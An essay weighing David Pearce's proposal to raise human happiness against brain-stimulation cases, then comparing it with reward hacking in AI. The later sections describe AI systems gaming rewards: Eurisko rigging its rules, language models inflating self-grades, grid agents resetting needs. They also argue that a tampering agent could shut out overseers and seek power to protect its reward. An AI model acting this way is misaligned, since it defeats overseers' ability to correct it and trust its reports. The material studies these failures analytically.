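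The closest human parallel to the rat is a 48-year-old woman whose case Portenoy and colleagues (1986) reported. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full power. She never reached orgasm. As Mind Hacks recounts, she eventually stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

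This patient begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Berridge's distinction would predict this if "wanting" had overpowered her considered goals. She also often tampered with the device to get a stronger current, either because the old setting had lost some of its effect or because she craved more. Over two years she developed anxiety, a sense of detachment from herself and "virtually complete inactivity". She didn't die, but her case is a real example of the passivity that people fear from artificial pleasure.

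A 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety asked for something much more modest. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and when he went to a hospital in Tübingen to have the battery changed, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages. The ratings below, out of 10, come from Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
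|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which made him feel roughly normal. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn it up because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that people should leave room for natural swings in mood. The patient accepted this and went home, but later stopped coming to check-ups.

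Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in their 2012 paper *How Happy Is Too Happy?* They found no convincing objection in principle to raising a healthy person's happiness by brain stimulation. Their objections were practical: a small change in the settings can turn a good mood into mania, the treatment is expensive, and nobody knows whether healthy people would benefit.

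For Pearce, this patient is a better example than the rat. He wanted a higher baseline, which is close to the goal of paradise-engineering. He didn't ask for a button or the highest setting, and he disliked having too much current. But his doctors lost touch with him, so nobody knows how he would have lived at 4 volts.

Specialists disagree about the risk. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who treats depression by stimulating a different brain area, told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system will produce people "who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer replied that he had never seen even mild mania in patients whose medial forebrain bundle he had stimulated. At worst, he said, too much current made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

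The human cases are consistent with Pearce's claim about unhappy people, but they hardly test it. B-19 was suicidal, and the woman with the thalamic electrode had been in pain for over a decade, according to io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*. Surgeons put electrodes only into people with serious illnesses, so there is no group of contented people for comparison. "Malaise" is also broad enough to cover almost anyone who needs brain surgery. Some of the woman's misery developed during her compulsive use of the electrode and may have resulted from it.

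An experiment on mice suggests that unhappiness may not fully explain compulsion. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a port to trigger a laser that activated their dopamine neurons. The experimenters then added a foot shock to every third burst. Some mice quickly cut back, while others carried on. The two groups had been willing to work about equally hard for the laser, and nothing in the procedure had made one group more miserable, so differences in compulsion can apparently appear among animals with the same training.

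### Would happy people get stuck?

Pearce's general reply to the charge of passivity is that it is unhappiness that makes people passive. In the 2007 talk, he says that prolonged low mood leads to learned helplessness, in which an animal or person stops trying to escape a bad situation, while higher hedonic tone strengthens motivation. He adds that happier people respond to a wider range of rewards and explore more than depressed people, so they are less likely to get stuck in a rut.

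Mayberg's patients support the first half of this. She compares depression to driving with one foot on the accelerator and the other on the brake, and says her treatment lifts the foot off the brake. But she describes the treatment as taking people from minus 10 to 0. Pearce wants to take them far above 0, and a benefit at the bottom of the scale may not continue all the way up. *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*, an anonymous critique that Pearce published on his site, cites the psychologist Joe Forgas's finding that happy people pay less attention to the outside world and to social norms.

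The evidence on exploration is mixed too. Berridge describes a man in Cologne who, when doctors first switched on his nucleus accumbens electrode, said he had never visited the city's famous cathedral. He went the next day. A woman with a different electrode became very talkative and fell in love with two neurologists. In both cases, the new motivation was directed at something in the outside world, much as Pearce would hope. But Berridge adds that repeated activation tends to focus "wanting" on a particular target, with addiction as the extreme case. So increased motivation can broaden a person's interests at first and narrow them later.

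In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute tries to find a way around this problem. He uses "wireheading" broadly, for any change to the brain's reward system that makes someone happy all the time, and thinks it deserves a serious defence. He distinguishes fast euphoria, which comes from stimulants, exercise or anticipation, from slow euphoria, which comes from opioids or a hug. He also adds a "spiritual" kind, linked to a person's view of the big picture.

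Each kind of euphoria is risky if it is the only one a person feels. Pearce writes that fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, and that people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant activity for tens of hours. He therefore wants each kind of euphoria to dampen itself and make the next one easier to reach. His imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, are always happy but never feel compelled to stay in one state. They are full of energy in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night.

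This is a clever answer to boredom and repetition, because it restores satiation without any suffering. But if the cycle ran at the same rate whatever happened, the changes in mood would carry no information about events. For example, a fire in the afternoon should interrupt Leona's creative period. Gómez-Emilsson partly addresses this by requiring that wireheads keep an accurate picture of their surroundings and go on learning. That brings his proposal quite close to Pearce's gradients, and nobody knows how to build either one. He expects the research to cost billions of dollars.

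### Cheerful people and Jo Cameron

Pearce's best evidence that very happy people can be active comes from people with a constantly cheerful and energetic temperament, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. In the 2007 talk, Pearce says that they respond appropriately to events and tend to be productive and creative. He would like everyone to be born hyperthymic, and later generations to be happier still.

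Hyperthymic people show that cheerfulness and activity can go together. But Pearce cites no study for his description of them, and part of it follows from the definition. He excludes people who are manic or bipolar, which probably removes those whose high spirits led to ruinous spending or a stay in hospital and leaves a group selected partly for functioning well.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Happiness may make people productive, success may make them happy, or an energetic temperament may make them both happy and productive. In the last case, engineers could raise hedonic tone without raising energy. A trial to test this would have to raise some people's mood and compare them with a similar control group over years, not just hours.

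Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain, fear or anxiety, is a more striking example. Doctors noticed her condition in her mid-sixties, when she needed hardly any painkillers after a hand operation that is usually very painful. Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019 that she lacked a small piece of DNA near a gene called FAAH and carried a common variant of the gene itself. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like messenger that the brain produces, and she had unusually high levels of anandamide in her blood. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

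Cameron worked and raised children, so her life is a good counterexample to the idea that people need anxiety to get anything done. In a 2026 post on HedWeb, Pearce says that she thought her default mood was "normal", and he suspects that other extremely happy people remain undiscovered for the same reason.

Cameron's case also shows what can go wrong. She has often cut or burned herself without noticing, and sometimes realised she was burning only when she smelled her flesh. One of her hips had badly degenerated before anyone found out, because it didn't hurt. She also reports memory lapses, such as losing a word in mid-sentence. Pearce can fairly reply that he wants to replace pain with another warning signal, whereas Cameron has no substitute. But this means her case gives no evidence that the replacement would work.

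A single case also can't show what causes her good spirits. Anandamide affects pain, mood and memory, so the cause might be the chemical's direct effect on mood, a life without pain, or something unrelated to her rare genes. Doctors also found her because she had survived into her sixties. Someone with the same genes who died young from an unnoticed infection would be much less likely to appear in a medical journal.

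### Is happiness enough?

Happy people could be busy and still have lost something important. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who has criticised Pearce in print, compares transhumanist hopes with older utopias in *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012). Cockaigne was the medieval land of plenty, where food and leisure came without work. The comparison fits wireheading better than gradients of bliss, in which some things would still be worth more effort than others. But it still raises the question of whether people would have anything serious to do in a life with nothing bad in it.

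The anonymous critic argues more specifically that if well-being no longer depends on circumstances, people may care less about freedom and other things they now need to be happy. Pearce answers that happy people are harder to control than depressed ones, and points to animal experiments in which mood-boosting drugs raised an animal's status in its group. The critic replies that a dictator could allow drugs that make people calm and ban those that make them confident. That seems right, and it applies to genes as well, especially if the state has a say in who is born. The critic would settle for abolishing unbearable suffering and leaving milder kinds alone.

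In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick made the classic case that well-being is more than pleasure. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

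Some of that reluctance may be attachment to the life we already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been on such a machine all along, many of them chose to stay. But even if Nozick is right, his argument is much stronger against wireheading than against a higher set-point. A happier novelist still has to write the novel, her friends are real, and she can still prefer Mozart to Beethoven. On the revised view, flourishing includes achievement, relationships and knowledge, and raising the set-point wouldn't replace any of them.

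That reply works unless happiness conflicts with the other goods, as it sometimes does. Suppose a man's wife dies and, because of his genes, he feels good that week instead of wonderful. He arranges the funeral, looks after the children and misses her only in the sense that he would rather she were alive. Pearce would say that his mood has dropped by the right amount and that nothing useful is missing. Many people would think he ought to be in pain, because such pain is part of having loved her. Pearce's theory cannot accommodate this objection, since it counts such pain only as preventable suffering.

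## What the argument shows about reward in AI

Roman Yampolskiy's computer science paper *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) cites Pearce for the claim that a rat will stimulate itself without rest and cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. Yampolskiy adds that the rat loses all interest in food, water, sleep and sex and dies early, which is the weakest part of the story. His argument doesn't depend on that part, because he only needs the rat as an example of a creature that gets a reward without doing what the reward normally encourages.

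Yampolskiy finds the same pattern in counterfeiters, in students who hack into school computers to change their grades, and in couples who use contraception. Narrower terms are more useful for AI. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a system tries actions and gets a numerical reward for the results, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward measure without doing the intended task. AI wireheading, or reward tampering, is reward hacking in which the system alters or controls the reward signal itself. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each item it puts in a bin, emptying and refilling the bin is ordinary reward hacking, while changing the points counter is AI wireheading.

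An early case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Lenat often left it running overnight and found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule got credit for almost everything by adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed successful ideas. Lenat solved the problem by keeping the code that judged success separate from the code that Eurisko could change.

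### When an agent would tamper

Researchers later asked which kinds of agent would tamper if they could. Yampolskiy summarises work from 2011 by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent control its own sensor readings. An agent that maximises reward will use the box, because the reward is part of what it observes. An agent that seeks only to preserve its original code won't modify itself. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguished changing the function that computes the reward from changing the information that goes into it.

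Brian Tomasik (2014), who writes about reducing suffering, argues that a sophisticated agent would usually refuse to tamper. In his view, this depends on whether the agent judges an action by its current goals or by the goals and beliefs it will have afterwards. He applies this distinction to Nozick's experience machine, using the example of a parent who gives each child's happiness half the weight of her own.

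Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent's happiness is 6 and her two children's is 8 each. If she counts each child's happiness at half weight, her life scores 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. In the machine, her happiness would rise to 10 while the neglected children's fell to 2 each, for a score of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so she should refuse by her present standards. Once inside, however, she would believe that the children were perfectly happy at 10 each and would score her life at 20, so an agent that uses the later score would plug itself in.

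Tomasik admits that his argument is speculative and that he has heard of AI systems that wireheaded themselves. The argument also applies only to agents with goals about the outside world, because an agent that pursues only a high reward number already has a reason to tamper with it. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem remained unsolved for highly capable machines, even though many people expected such machines to choose not to wirehead. Both men reasoned about idealised agents, and it took experiments to show what ordinary training produces.

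### Language models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first released in November 2025, tested what happens when a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. They begin with a short proof that assumes rewards run from 0 to 1, cheating always earns 1, and honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1. With discount factor *g*, an agent that always cheats collects 1/(1 − *g*), while one that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible collects at most *r* + *g*/(1 − *g*). Cheating is therefore better by at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent cares about the future.

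The experiment trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score of the model's answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

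The clearest result came from Llama's summaries. In the selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and by 0.55 in the honest condition, so the models were already overconfident and became much more overconfident when they controlled the reward. The gap for film reviews was only about 0.20, perhaps because it is clearer what counts as a right answer. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

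The comparison between the honest and selfgrade conditions is good evidence, because both used the same prompts and differed only in the source of the reward. The absolute gaps are harder to interpret, because the outside score for summaries measured word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The drop in accuracy is also unsurprising, since nothing in the selfgrade condition rewarded a good answer. The experiment shows that training readily teaches small models to inflate their own grades when those grades determine their reward, but it doesn't show that a model would seek out a hidden reward channel and take it over.

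### A reward that can be satisfied

If the reward an agent can get from tampering is limited, it might do better to tamper briefly and then do its task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Metoyer tested this with agents in a small grid world. In the main task, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Finishing earned a reward of up to 1, and less if the agent was slow.

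The agent also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew with time and fell when the agent relieved it. Metoyer measured the total need by adding the squares of the three levels, which gives 0.75 at the start. The agent earned a reward equal to any fall in this total and a penalty equal to any rise. Over a whole attempt, the rewards minus the penalties therefore equal the starting total minus the final total, and can never exceed 0.75.

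Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The best plan was to use it once or twice and still reach the goal, which earned at least 1.46 after discounting on each of 200 sampled layouts. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. But agents with the reset action learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without the action.

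Despite the resemblance to the rat at its lever, the agents' choices stayed close to random, and in the two settings where needs grew more slowly they pressed the reset less often than chance. Of the 77 runs in which the agent reached the goal at some point and later failed, the agent had partly learned the task first in only 7. Most of the agents therefore had no skill to abandon for the reset. Metoyer suggests that random presses were already enough to keep the needs low, so the occasional reward for reaching the goal had too little influence on training, but he didn't test this explanation.

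Penalizing the agent for each reset solved the problem. The results below are for one setting of the main task, with 20 runs at each penalty level.

| Cost per reset | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

Metoyer says the paper makes no claim about evolved rewards, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a test of higher hedonic set-points. Someone with a higher set-point would still feel better after some actions than after others. The reset removed most of that difference, because opening a door brings no relief to an agent whose needs are already at zero. The reset models wireheading, which Pearce also opposes.

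The study does suggest a harder question for Pearce about learning. Solving the task earned about twice as much reward as failing, so the rewards carried the information he considers necessary for intelligent behaviour, but the agents didn't learn from it. A child with a very high set-point would also have to learn from differences in pleasure, and a difference big enough to guide an adult might be too rare or too faint for a child to learn from. The study can't settle this, because it tested only one learning algorithm in two toy worlds, but it is a reason to test whether animals with raised set-points learn normally, as well as whether they choose sensibly between options they already know.

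### Does constant reward rule out intelligence?

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) writes that "uniform bliss and uniform despair are inconsistent with intelligent agency". The training method that Africa and Ting used supports a narrower version of this claim. After each answer, the method subtracts a running average of past rewards from the new reward and adjusts the model according to the difference. If every answer earns 1, the average soon reaches 1, the difference falls to zero, and the model stops learning. If the experimenters added 0.2 to every reward, the average would rise by 0.2 and learning would continue as before.

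But a system that has stopped learning can keep using what it has learned. Developers normally stop rewarding a language model when its training ends, and the model can still translate documents or write code. So for AI, constant reward prevents learning from reward, which is a much weaker claim than Pearce's.

An agent that plans ahead can also act on a difference that it has never experienced. Suppose it has tampered with its reward signal and receives a reward of 1 at every step until someone disconnects it, with a discount factor of 0.99. If there is a 1% chance of disconnection after each step, its expected discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If it can remove that risk, the total is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Guarding the signal would therefore roughly double its expected total, even though its reward has never varied. Yampolskiy describes an extreme version, in which a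 machine kills everyone who might interfere with its reward.

Pearce could reply that this reward isn't uniform, because it varies between the futures that the agent compares. That is true, but the agent doesn't have to feel the difference to act on it. People in constant bliss would feel no unease about a failing machine, but an agent that compares numbers doesn't need to feel uneasy. Pearce already accepts something similar when he allows that people in constant bliss could leave their decisions to machines.

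This matters because Pearce thinks wireheads are no threat to anyone else. He says a wirehead has no more ambition to convert everyone else than a junkie has to turn everyone into junkies. He also expects selection to work against machines that turn inwards, and so expects that wireheads won't colonise the galaxy. But an agent that guards its reward signal would benefit from power, spare parts and distance from people who could alter it, so it might expand for the sake of its reward. And if selection consists of developers shutting down the systems they catch tampering, any that tamper undetected will survive.

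The danger depends on the agent understanding its own situation. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter in the same book as Pearce's, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) doubted that the reinforcement learners of the time could become superintelligent. They argued that those agents had no model of themselves and so couldn't protect or improve their own hardware. Metoyer's agents weren't guarding anything either. But this is a limit of particular designs, and Africa and Ting point out that advanced language models are increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them. They worry that such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it, even if the grades no longer affected its reward.

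### Is raising human happiness a form of reward hacking?

Critics of Pearce can reverse the comparison and argue that if an AI system achieves nothing by raising its own reward, perhaps people would achieve nothing by raising their own happiness. The 2026 revision on HedWeb, which Claude drafted, replies that reward hacking requires a gap between what designers want and the signal they use to measure it. Nobody designed human beings to flourish and then chose pleasure as a rough measure of success, so there is no gap to exploit. The revision calls the hedonic system "the organism's own evaluation of its state". It adds that nobody objects to curing malaria on the grounds that health is only a proxy for flourishing.

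That reply is hard to reconcile with Pearce's account of where emotions come from. His original essay says that fear, sadness and restless discontent exist because they helped our ancestors reproduce. The revision itself says that natural selection favored the success of our genes, regardless of our well-being. So something can feel good without leading to descendants, and people take advantage of this whenever they use contraception. Tomasik describes humans as rebelling against what their genes "intended".

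But this gap gives us no reason to put up with unhappiness. A company that trains an AI system has purposes, and a system that fails to serve those purposes may harm people. Genes have no purposes in that sense, and nobody wrongs them by using a condom or by feeling cheerful without a reproductive reason. The revision is therefore right that raising the set-point needn't cheat anyone, though it is wrong about the gap.

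Addiction is a bigger problem for the revision, because a person's reward system can conflict with her other goals. The woman with the thalamic electrode begged her family to keep the control away from her, so she was judging her reward system by her other goals and finding it at fault. A defender of the revision could say that her wanting had gone wrong, not her pleasure, but pleasure can mislead people too. A man on heroin may feel wonderful while an infection spreads up his arm. He is plainly not in a good state, but if his feelings are simply his own evaluation of that state, it is hard to say what is wrong with the evaluation.

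Pearce has a better defence than saying that humans have no designer. A higher set-point, unlike wireheading, can leave feelings responsive to events. Whether a particular genetic change would do so is an empirical question. If it made people happy but also stopped them noticing infections or failing friendships, it would have the same fault as AI wireheading, even if no one designed them.

### One word for two things

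The comparison between rats and machines also leaves out whether the machine feels anything. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), Pearce argues that digital computers can't be conscious, mainly because of the binding problem. Different groups of brain cells process an object's colour, edges and movement, yet we experience one object in one scene. Pearce thinks separate cells passing signals could no more produce a single mind than the population of China could by holding hands. He suggests that quantum states spread across the brain do the binding, and leaves open whether a quantum computer in the distant future could do it too.

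The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that the brain's warmth destroys quantum states like these within about a ten-trillionth of a second, apparently far too quickly for them to be useful in thinking. Pearce replies that experience might consist of a very rapid succession of these states, and that future instruments could test the idea. Until the idea is tested, his confidence that computers feel nothing rests on a speculative theory. Yampolskiy takes a more cautious position that doesn't depend on this theory. He says only that he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain as humans do.

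If Pearce is right, AI wireheading involves no pleasure. Wireheading separates a person's feelings from the events that would normally cause them, and a computer's reward number from the task it was supposed to measure. The information argument applies to both because it concerns whether a signal varies with events, not what it feels like. We can ask the moral question of whether a life of constant bliss would be good for the person living it, but with an unconscious machine we can only ask what it fails to do and whom it harms.

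Even if Pearce is wrong and some computers have feelings, a high reward wouldn't necessarily feel pleasant to them. During training, the reward is a number that other software uses to adjust the system, and the system may never receive it as an input. In animals, too, wanting something and liking it are partly separate.

Treating reward and pleasure as the same thing could be disastrous. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an extremely powerful machine whose goal is to maximise pleasure, which its designers have defined as anything that functions as a reward signal. The machine might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each raising its reward to the highest number it could. On Pearce's view, the machine would have used up everything around it without making anyone happy.
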